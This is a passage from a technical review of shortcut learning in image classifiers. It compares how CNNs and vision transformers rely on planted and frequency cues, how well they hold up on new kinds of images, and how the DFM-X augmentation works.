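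In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) compared networks of more similar size, a small DINOv3 and a CLIP image network, each with about 86 million parameters and 16-pixel patches. They removed every frequency below 32 cycles per image, trained a linear layer on 16 filtered images per class, and averaged the results over 11 image sets. DINOv3 reached 56.1% accuracy, or 65% of its accuracy on unfiltered images, and CLIP reached 36.7%, or 49%. DINOv3 evidently does not need 840 million parameters to make good use of fine detail. However, this test measures only what a network can do without low frequencies, not how much it relies on them when they are present.

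The remaining possible explanations are the pretraining images and the training method. Şirin and colleagues suggest that training on captions rewards broad descriptions of objects, and note that CLIP was trained without the elaborate augmentations used for DINOv2 and DINOv3. *Beyond Compression* found that CLIP's last step, which maps image features into the space it shares with text, favours no frequency band beyond the effect of compression, so if captions are responsible, they must act on the image network itself.

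CLIP also encodes fine detail. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that CLIP's features were substantially better than those of DINOv2 and DINOv3 for detecting the faint frequency traces left by image generators, though the networks differed in size. One possible reason is that DINO training makes a network's features insensitive to small local changes. How networks rank on fine detail can therefore depend on whether that detail is the weave of a fabric or a trace that no person would notice.

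The order of training images can change a model's frequency bias even when the learning method stays the same. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trained a DINOv2 model on low-frequency images first and full images later, and reports that this gave the model a bias towards high frequencies.

Separating the effect of captions from that of pretraining images would require comparing two networks of the same size trained on the same images. Bensaid and colleagues describe a DINO model trained without captions on the images used for MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model, which makes such a comparison possible. If MetaCLIP relied on the average colour of terrain and the DINO model did not, the cause would have to be the captions or another difference in training method.

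## How much architecture and training change reliance on a planted cue

Average colour is a naturally occurring cue for terrain, and it is hard to say how much of it comes from the ground and how much from the weather. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a cue, such as a white square, that predicts the label in the training images. The experimenter trains every architecture on the same images, then tests the networks on images where the cue is absent or misleading. The loss of accuracy shows how much each network relies on the cue when the whole image is available. However, planted cues are often cruder than the ones in photographs.

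### When every cue predicts the label equally well

A network may prefer one cue simply because it predicts the label better than the others. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, removed that difference by building training sets in which every cue determines the label. Earlier papers had used similar designs, but this was the first study devoted to how networks choose among cues. For example, class 1 might contain only red squares, class 2 only green ellipses and class 3 only blue triangles. The test images then include all nine combinations, and the network's answer to a red triangle shows whether it uses colour or shape. With *K* cues that take *L* values each, the score of network *f* for cue *k* is

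$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\bigl[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_k\bigr]$$

where $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is an image with those values. A network that uses only colour scores 1 for colour. It scores 1/3 for shape, because the two cues agree in three of the nine combinations.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet20 and a small ViT on pictures of simple objects, ten times each from different starting weights. All three relied heavily on colour, with scores near 1. The fully connected network and the ViT used almost nothing else, while the ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age.

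The proposed explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. The theory behind this bounds the probability that random weights compute a function *f*:

$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of the function, and *a* and *b* are constants. Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to label the training images by that cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the networks' order of preference for the cues. When the researchers took networks that used other cues, disturbed their weights and resumed training, the networks tended to switch to colour.

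The shared preference for colour is good evidence that different architectures can rely on the same cue for the same reason. But the estimates of complexity come only from ResNet20, and colour is easy for any network to detect. A cue that is simple for one architecture and difficult for another could produce different rankings, and position is the obvious candidate.

### A cue made of position

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white 4 × 4 pixel patch to every training image, in a position that encoded the class. They used four datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The networks were almost perfect on test images with the patch and much worse on images without it. On all four datasets, ViTs lost the most accuracy and CNNs the least, with fully connected networks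 in between. Higher learning rates and longer training increased the drop in accuracy.

Position coding may help explain the ViT's greater reliance on the patch, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. A standard ViT adds a learned position code to each image patch, so it can represent "white, top left" from the start. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere and must infer position indirectly, for instance from the distance to the image border. However, a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, which should make position very easy to use, and it still relied on the patch less than the ViT did.

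The small training sets may also have affected the ranking. Suhail and Sethi subtracted accuracy without the patch from accuracy with it, but did not compare the result with networks trained on unmarked images. Suppose that, when trained on unmarked CIFAR-10 images, a ViT would reach 80% and a CNN 93%. If both score 100% with the patch, the ViT's gap is 13 points larger even if the patch harms neither network. Suhail and Sethi also give no model sizes or details of the position coding, so the result is weak evidence that transformers are generally more prone to shortcuts.

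CNNs can learn position cues too. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for every image of a class. They then tested the trained networks on unaltered images.

| Network | Trained on original images | Trained with the altered pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 15.6% |
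| DenseNet-121 | 94.1% | 11.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.1% | 12.8% |
| CVT (compact transformer) | 87.5% | 18.2% |
| CCT (compact transformer with convolutions) | 89.0% | 18.0% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so one altered data set misled both designs almost completely. All the scores are so close to 10% that the differences between networks are weak evidence of which is more resistant.

Wu and colleagues also tested the pixel's position and colour separately in ResNet-18. Accuracy on unaltered images fell to 46% when the pixel kept its position but had a random colour, and only to 85% when it kept its colour but changed position. The fixed position did more damage even though training included random shifts and flips. Convolution evidently doesn't block position shortcuts in every network, although the star-and-moon example of Geirhos and colleagues suggested that it does.

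Changing the training made far more difference than changing the network. WideResNets with between 0.4 and 146 million parameters all had accuracies from 15% to 22%, with no clear trend. For ResNet-18, erasing random squares from the training images raised accuracy from 16% to 62%, RandAugment raised it to 71%, and the two together raised it to 80%. Whether a training method helps also depends on the kind of cue. Training on images deliberately altered to mislead the network lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 11%, but it did protect the network against a different planted cue, faint noise spread over the whole image.

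### A cue in the same place for every class

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, used a cue that does not depend on position, a small handwritten digit blended into the top left corner of each CIFAR-10 image. In the training set with the shortcut, the digit matched the class in nearly all images. A comparison network learned from images with random digits, which provides the baseline missing from the patch experiment. The table shows error rates on test images with random digits for networks trained from scratch with the AdamW optimiser, including DeiT-Ti, a small transformer.

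| Network | Strong digit: random → matching | Rise | Faint digit: random → matching | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 18.7% → 63.3% | 44.6 | 18.4% → 25.2% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.0% → 48.4% | 41.4 | 6.7% → 35.1% | 28.4 |
| VGG-11 | 7.0% → 57.5% | 50.5 | 6.7% → 46.1% | 39.4 |

With the strong digit, the transformer had the highest error, but VGG-11's error rose most from its baseline, so comparing errors without a baseline would have wrongly suggested that the transformer was the most reliant on the digit. With the faint digit, the transformer was by far the least affected.

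The optimiser also changed the ranking. With SGD and the strong digit, the rise was 31.7 points for DeiT-Ti and 42.0 for ResNet-18, so DeiT-Ti went from relying on the digit slightly more than ResNet-18 to relying on it clearly less. After pretraining on ImageNet, all three networks relied less on the strong digit, and DeiT-Ti (14.1 points) fell between ConvNeXt-T (9.7) and ResNet-18 (21.0). These results don't support a general ranking of transformers and CNNs by reliance on the cue.

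### Pretraining can reverse the ranking

In the Waterbirds data set, the planted cue is the background. The images show photographed birds pasted onto water or land, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned pretrained networks on these images and measured each network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately.

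| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B / DeiT-B | 86 | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| ViT-S / DeiT-S | 22 | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 24 | 75.1% | 63.5% |
| BiT, ResNet-101 | 43 | 77.5% | 64.9% |
| BiT, wide ResNet-50 | 211 | 80.5% | 60.3% |

The two transformers did better than the CNNs after pretraining on the larger collection but worse after pretraining on the smaller one. A ViT-B and a DeiT-B have the same architecture but differ by 45 points, a larger gap than between any two networks in the same column. Pretraining data may not be the only cause, because the DeiT recipe also uses different augmentation.

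Ghosal and colleagues found that restricting attention to nearby patches made a ViT much more dependent on the background, so relating distant parts of the image may help when pretraining is good enough. But *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), which included ConvNeXt, found no qualitative difference between CNNs and transformers. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found on ImageNet that the training routine can substantially change how much the same ViT design relies on cues outside the object.

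These findings make the missing details of ViT-B's training in the 2023 transfer test more important. The difference in cue reliance between a ViT-B pretrained on a large image collection and one trained only on ten classes could be as large as the difference between a transformer and a CNN.

### How reliably the cue predicts the label

A cue that is right nine times in ten leaves a network some reason to learn the object. One that is always right leaves very little. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied this reliability by laying a texture over CIFAR-10 photographs and changing the probability *p* that the texture matched the class. With *K* classes, the information the texture carries about the label, in bits, is

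$$I=\log_2 K-H(p)-(1-p)\log_2(K-1),\qquad H(p)=-\bigl[(1-p)\log_2(1-p)+p\log_2 p\bigr]$$

Here *H*(*p*) measures the uncertainty about whether a given texture matches the class.

The table averages the results over raw pixels and six pretrained networks: two ResNets, ConvNeXt, ViT-B, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP). The networks were frozen, and only a linear classifier was trained on their features. In the test images, texture and object belonged to different classes.

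| Texture matches the class | Information (bits) | Answers naming the object | Answers naming the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 1.72 | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Raising the cue's match with the class from 75% to 100% adds slightly less information than raising it from chance to 75%, but it lowers accuracy nearly three times as much. A few exceptions in the training data evidently do a lot to keep the object useful. Most of the individual networks showed the same trend. In a similar test on textured digits, which also included a Swin transformer, accuracy fell even more, from 58.9% to 0.5%.

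Since the pretrained features stayed fixed, these tests show how easily a classifier can pick up a shortcut from features learned elsewhere, but not what a ViT would learn if it trained on the textured photographs from the start. Park and colleagues trained networks from the start on textured images from CIFAR-10, but only with CNNs. Training with an uninformative texture first gave 30.5% accuracy on conflicting images, but one pass through images with a highly predictive texture cut this to 4.7%, and 48 passes cut it to zero. Fine-tuning can therefore undo the benefit of removing a shortcut early in training.

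Among small networks of both designs trained on simpler images, the ranking depended on the task. After training on digits with a texture that always predicted the digit, a small attention network named the digit in 48.0% of images where the two conflicted, and a small CNN did so in 3.2%. On four simple shapes with a highly predictive texture, a small ViT and a small CNN did about equally badly, at 3.8% and 5.6%.

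### Changing only the activation function

So far, the training data and training method have explained more than the choice between convolution and attention. The strongest case against explaining cue reliance by data alone comes from a much smaller change to the network, replacing its activation function. This is the fixed curve that each unit applies to the sum of its weighted inputs. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* learned new curves, each defined by about 50 points, and tested how they changed which cue a network relied on.

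The training images paired a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, much as in Shah and colleagues' test. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing when only the photograph was informative. A network of the same size, trained on the same images but with an activation curve optimised for the photographs, made more use of the photographs. The training data therefore cannot fully explain which cue a network uses. The result also qualifies Scimeca and colleagues' account, because the rule that is simplest for a network depends partly on how the network is built.

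The search for the new curve used validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know which cue was right. The networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 32 units, and after enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits. For ordinary image classification, the search starting from ReLU produced curves very similar to GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU. ResNets normally use ReLU and ViTs use GeLU, so activation functions are unlikely to explain much of the difference between these two designs. The experiment shows that architecture can change which cue a network relies on, but it does not show that switching from a CNN to a transformer does.

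### Where the network encodes the cue

Tsoy and Konstantinov also asked which layers are responsible for a shortcut. They divided each network into six consecutive blocks and trained two copies side by side, one on clean images (where the cue is uninformative) and one partly on images with the shortcut. The copies shared some blocks, which learned only from one kind of image. This let the researchers measure two effects of the early blocks on the error rate for clean test images:

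$$\text{encoding}=\text{error}(\text{all blocks shortcut-trained})-\text{error}(\text{early blocks clean, later blocks shortcut-trained})$$

$$\text{forgetting}=\text{error}(\text{early blocks shortcut-trained, later blocks clean})-\text{error}(\text{all blocks clean})$$

Suppose the shortcut raises the error from 5% to 25%, but a network with clean early blocks has an error of 9%. Encoding in those blocks then accounts for 16 of the 20 percentage points, or 80%. Forgetting measures how far the early blocks have lost the object's own features, since clean later blocks can't recover them.

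The next table gives the share of encoding in the first three blocks of networks pretrained on ImageNet. For the third cue, the researchers chose photographs of celebrities so that hair colour was linked to gender.

| Network | Digit in the corner | Background behind a bird | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% |

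The transformer encoded the digit and the background earlier than the CNNs did. For gender, which takes more processing to detect, all four networks did most of the encoding late. The data set explained 46% of the variation in where encoding happened, the architecture 26%, and the optimiser 3%.

Part of the difference between architectures may come from how the researchers divided the networks. They split most of DeiT into four equal blocks but divided the CNNs where the feature maps shrink. ConvNeXt-T has half of its main layers in the fourth block, so it is unsurprising that much of the encoding happens there. ResNet-18's main blocks are equally deep, which makes it fairer to compare with DeiT, and DeiT still encoded the digit much earlier than ResNet-18 did.

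The final layer, which turns features into class scores, accounted for most of the forgetting in every network (76% to 81% with the digit cue and 67% to 80% with the background cue). The earlier layers therefore keep most of the object's features, even when the network's answers follow the shortcut. In the pretrained networks, the optimiser and the cue's reliability explained more of the variation in forgetting than the architecture did.

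A related experiment follows a cue through a network that has already finished training. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on an image with a cue and on a matching image without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the second image. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

$$W_l=\frac{z(x)-z_l}{z(x)-z(x_{\text{without cue}})}$$

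Here *z* is the score of the class the network originally predicted, and *z<sub>l</sub>* is that class's score after the replacement at layer *l*. If water in the background raises the score for "waterbird" from 3 to 8, and the replacement lowers it to 4, then *W* is 4/5. In both CNNs and transformers, a local replacement could still undo most of the cue's influence when the cue's effects first spread beyond its original location, but not in later layers. An intervention at the cue's location therefore has to come early enough, and the right layer varies from image to image.

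The images largely determine which cues are available, although architecture can make a cue such as position easier or harder to use. How strongly a network relies on a cue also depends on pretraining, augmentation, the optimiser and the activation function. Where the network encodes the cue depends on the kind of cue and the architecture. A CNN and a transformer can therefore learn the same shortcut from the same photographs and still need different remedies, because a repair aimed at the middle layers of a ResNet may come too late in a ViT that encodes the cue earlier.

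## What shared shortcuts do to accuracy on new kinds of images

An experimenter who plants a cue in the training images can also leave it out of the test images. With ordinary photographs, nobody controls whether a network's shortcut still works on a new set of images, so the shortcut can raise or lower the score. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses images that differ in kind from the training images, such as sketches or foggy photographs.

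Suppose a network classifies a share *s* of the images by a shortcut and the others by the rest of the object. If the shortcut gives the right answer for a share *c* of the new images, and the rest of the object does so for a share *o*, the network's accuracy is roughly

$$A=s\,c+(1-s)\,o$$

With *s* = 0.6 and *o* = 0.5, the network scores 0.77 if the cue survives in the new images and is right 95% of the time. If the cue is gone and the network is right only 10% of the time when it relies on the shortcut, it scores 0.26. A network without the shortcut would score 0.50 on both tests, so whether the shortcut helps or hurts accuracy depends on whether the cue survives.

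One set of experiments by Şirin and colleagues showed both effects. Light fog, which alters low frequencies, cut the accuracy of ResNet-50s trained on texture-driven images by as much as 70%. Light blur, which mostly alters high frequencies, made little difference, so testing only with blur would have made these networks seem robust.

Many standard out-of-distribution (OOD) tests may miss the harm that shortcuts can do. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary test images usually have higher OOD accuracy too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If networks gained ordinary accuracy from cues that fail elsewhere, the pattern should break down. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that it persists because most popular tests don't change the misleading cues enough to do harm. Averages can also hide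 the harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which the pattern reverses, and some of the groups they found contained more than half of the test set.

### A test set built around known shortcuts

Wang and colleagues designed a test set, ImageNet-SCT (for "ShortCut Tests"), that preserves only some cues. It has ten classes of 70 images, and each class is related to one in ImageNet-10. The images come in seven styles: art, cartoon, deviantart, painting, sculpture, sketch and toy. The networks still assign one of the ten ImageNet-10 labels, so the correct label for a horse is "zebra".

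Three of the pairs test particular shortcuts. Horses are shaped like zebras but have no stripes, so a texture shortcut for zebra should fail. Tabby cats are shaped roughly like Siamese cats, so a shape shortcut should still work. Fishing vessels are much smaller than container ships but have similar textures, so a texture shortcut should still work. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) of the six convolutional networks on the unfiltered images.

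| Network | Horse | Tabby cat | Fishing vessel | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| ResNet18, AutoAugment | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ResNet18, AugMix | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| ResNet18, SIN training | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| ResNet50 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| VGG16 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Every network does far worse here than on ImageNet-10, where the averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. ResNet18 recognised 2 of the 70 horses, as one would expect if it had learned to identify zebras by their stripes.

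The horse result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. The SIN-trained network, which had no zebra shortcut at the 5% cut-off, recognised no horses. Stripes also distinguish a zebra from a horse, so a network that had learned exactly what a zebra is might well not label a horse "zebra". "Ox" is on the list too, and one network had already given that label to a photograph of a horse. A fairer test would use paintings of zebras and toy zebras, with and without stripes.

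### Did surviving cues raise the scores?

Wang and colleagues write that tabby cat and fishing vessel score above average, and that the surviving shortcuts therefore give a false impression of generalisation. In their figures, fishing vessel does score above average in five of the six networks, all but the one trained with AutoAugment, but tabby cat does not in five of the six.

The sixth network, trained on SIN, probably also scores below its average on tabby cat. Its score for that class is listed as 0.4914, but no whole number of images out of 70 gives that share. With 33 correct images, the score would be 0.4714, and the average over the ten classes would be exactly the stated 0.48714.

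The fishing vessel result is also less clear than it looks. The horse class pulls every network's average down. Without it, ResNet18's average rises to 0.40, and the difference between that and its 0.43 for fishing vessel is well within the range of chance for 70 images. More importantly, the scores don't follow the strength of the ship shortcut. The SIN-trained network had practically lost that shortcut, yet it has the highest fishing vessel score and the largest lead over its own average. The network trained with AugMix, which had strengthened the shortcut, scores barely above its average.

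Filtering the new images tests more directly whether a cue survives. Wang and colleagues filtered the ImageNet-SCT images with the networks' top-5% frequency maps from ImageNet-10. The table lists the TPR, then the false positive rate (FPR), for the shortcuts they had named.

| Network | Map and new class | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-SCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | zebra, tested on horse | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
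| ResNet18 | container ship, tested on fishing vessel | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.34 |
| ResNet18, AugMix | container ship, tested on fishing vessel | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.50 / 0.20 |
| ResNet50 | container ship, tested on fishing vessel | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.49 / 0.32 |
| VGG16 | container ship, tested on fishing vessel | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.41 |
| ResNet50 | airliner, tested on military aircraft | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
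| ResNet18, SIN training | Siamese cat, tested on tabby cat | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.93 / 0.74 |

ResNet18 gave the ship label to 21% of the filtered fishing vessel images but to 34% of all the other filtered images, so the ship frequencies no longer helped it identify ships. They still helped the AugMix network and, to a lesser extent, ResNet50. The SIN-trained network still favoured the label "siamese cat", but it gave that label to three-quarters of the images without a cat. A bias towards a label can therefore carry over to new images even when most of the useful information behind it is lost.

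The 2023 maps also missed many shortcuts. Wang and colleagues call fire truck a good example of generalisation without a shortcut, and its TPR of 0.61 is ResNet18's highest. But HFSS, the later search method, found strong shortcuts in ResNet50 for five of the ten ImageNet-10 classes. ResNet50's average TPR is 0.30 on the five related classes in ImageNet-SCT and 0.45 on the other five. Nearly all of this gap comes from horse and fire truck, and without them the averages are 0.36 and 0.38.

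Wang and colleagues did not test ViT-B on ImageNet-SCT. The results on it therefore show some of the effects of shortcuts on convolutional networks, but not whether a transformer that relies on the same cue fails on the same images.

### Shortcut classes in both kinds of network

The best evidence for that comparison is the 2025 study that introduced HFSS. It compared classes with and without frequency shortcuts in ResNets, ViT-B and the compact transformer CCT, all trained on ImageNet-1k.

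| Test images | What changes | Shortcut classes against other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | new photographs of the same classes | better |
| Corrupted photographs | noise, blur, weather and similar damage | better |
| FGSM attack | tiny changes chosen to mislead the network | better |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons and other renditions | worse |
| Sketches | no colour and little surface pattern | little difference |

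FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a simple attack that moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,c)\bigr)$$

Most of the table fits the two effects. A new photograph of a zebra still has stripes, and so does a noisy one, whereas a cartoon zebra may have a few thick lines instead of the usual pattern. Sketches are harder to explain. They remove even more texture than paintings do, so shortcut classes ought to lose the most accuracy there. Perhaps the networks do so badly on sketches of every class that there is little room for a difference.

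The better results may also have a simpler cause, which is that the shortcut classes are easy. A class that a network can recognise from 5% of the frequencies is probably an easy one, and networks tend to recognise easy classes even in noisy images. To test this explanation, one would compare shortcut classes with other classes on which the network is equally accurate in ordinary photographs. Being easy can't explain why shortcut classes do worse on renditions, so that result is the most convincing sign of harm in the table.

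An engineer who replaced a ResNet with ViT-B would therefore probably not escape the problem with renditions.

### Why the network with the most shortcuts was more robust

CCT has by far the most shortcut classes of the four networks, yet it classified 57.7% of the corrupted photographs correctly, compared with 48.9% for ResNet50. If every frequency shortcut were harmful, CCT should have scored lower than ResNet50.

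The 2025 study's explanation is that an easily learned set of frequencies does no harm as long as it doesn't stop the network from learning other features. A filtered test can't detect those other features, because it shows only that one set is enough. Suppose a network has learned *m* separate cues for a class, any one of which is sufficient, and that a corruption leaves each cue usable with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains is

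$$1-(1-q)^m$$

For *q* = 0.5, this is 0.50 with one cue and 0.88 with three. The network with three cues is more robust, but it is also more likely to pass the filtered test, because a search can succeed by finding any of the three. A count of shortcut classes may therefore partly measure how many ways a network can recognise an object.

CCT's lead could also come from its training, because augmentation that resembles the corruptions directly improves accuracy on them. One could test whether CCT has other cues to rely on by deleting a class's shortcut frequencies from whole photographs. If CCT still recognised the class and ResNet50 didn't, the same kind of frequency set would be a useful extra cue for CCT but a weakness for ResNet50.

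Shortcut scores and OOD accuracy also diverge in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, the 2024 paper with two frequency augmentations. By the paper's own measure, each augmentation used alone made a ResNet-18 rely on more shortcuts in ImageNet-10. But on PACS, where a network trains on one style of picture, such as photographs, and is tested on the others, they raised accuracy from 46% to 63% and 66%. The comparison is loose because the data sets differ. The paper leaves the reliability of the shortcut score to later work.

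It seems better to call such a set of frequencies "sufficient" until a test shows harm. Calling it a "shortcut" assumes that the network neglects the rest of the object, which is plausible for ResNet18 and zebras but unproven for most of CCT's classes.

### Training on other classes' frequencies

If a shortcut does cause harm, one remedy is to make its frequencies useless for predicting the class. This is the idea behind *DFM-X*, the augmentation method in which trucks also appear with only the frequencies that dominate for cats. In each pass through the data, Wang and colleagues picked a fixed share of the training images at random and filtered each one with a randomly chosen map:

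$$\hat{x}_i=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl[\mathcal{F}(x_i)\odot \mathrm{DFM}_k\bigr],\qquad k\neq i$$

Here $x_i$ is an image of class *i*, $\mathrm{DFM}_k$ is the map of another class, $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. If the randomly chosen class was the image's own, the image stayed unchanged. A network that labels any image containing the cat frequencies as "cat" misclassifies trucks filtered with the cat map, so it has to learn what else distinguishes trucks.

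The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-C when DFM-X filtered 50% of the training images for ResNet18 and 30% for ResNet34.

| Other augmentation | ResNet18 | With DFM-X | ResNet34 | With DFM-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| AugMix | 83.5% | 84.6% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
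| AutoAugment | 82.8% | 84.4% | 83.7% | 85.7% |

DFM-X alone raised accuracy on corrupted images less than AugMix or AutoAugment alone, but adding it to either raised accuracy further. Wang and colleagues suggest that the older methods benefit from producing images similar to the corrupted ones in the test. For ResNet18, however, adding DFM-X to AugMix lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.4% to 92.0%. It also improved accuracy on images with noise but reduced it on those with blur or weather effects. When error on each kind of corruption is measured relative to the plain network's error, the combination is slightly worse overall than AugMix alone.

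The results on noise and blur make sense if DFM-X spreads a network's reliance over more frequencies. The usual kind of noise damages the whole spectrum fairly evenly, while blur removes high frequencies, including some that the network has only just learned to use. Şirin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they removed low-frequency shortcuts. Accuracy on foggy images improved by up to 40%, but accuracy on blurred images sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

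DFM-X also modestly improved accuracy under deliberate attacks, but not enough to be a real defence. With FGSM changing each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 60.7%, and ResNet34's from 58.1% to 63.1%. Under PGD, a stronger attack that takes ten smaller steps, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 38.4% to 45.9%, but ResNet34's only from 42.3% to 44.3%. When the limit was doubled to 8, PGD still succeeded against ResNet18 on 86% of the images.

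A design flaw could slightly inflate the figures. Wang and colleagues computed the maps on CIFAR-10's test images, and CIFAR-C consists of corrupted copies of those images, so the maps carried some information from the test into the training. The effect is probably small because there is only one mask per class, and computing the maps on training images would remove it.

Wang and colleagues also used ResNet18's maps to train ResNet34, but not a transformer, so they didn't test whether the same repair works across the two designs. One could test this by training one ViT with ResNet18's maps, a second with maps from another ViT, and a third with random masks that keep a similar mixture of frequencies. If ResNet18's maps helped about as much as the other ViT's maps and clearly more than the random masks, the two designs would share a weakness that the same repair could reduce.
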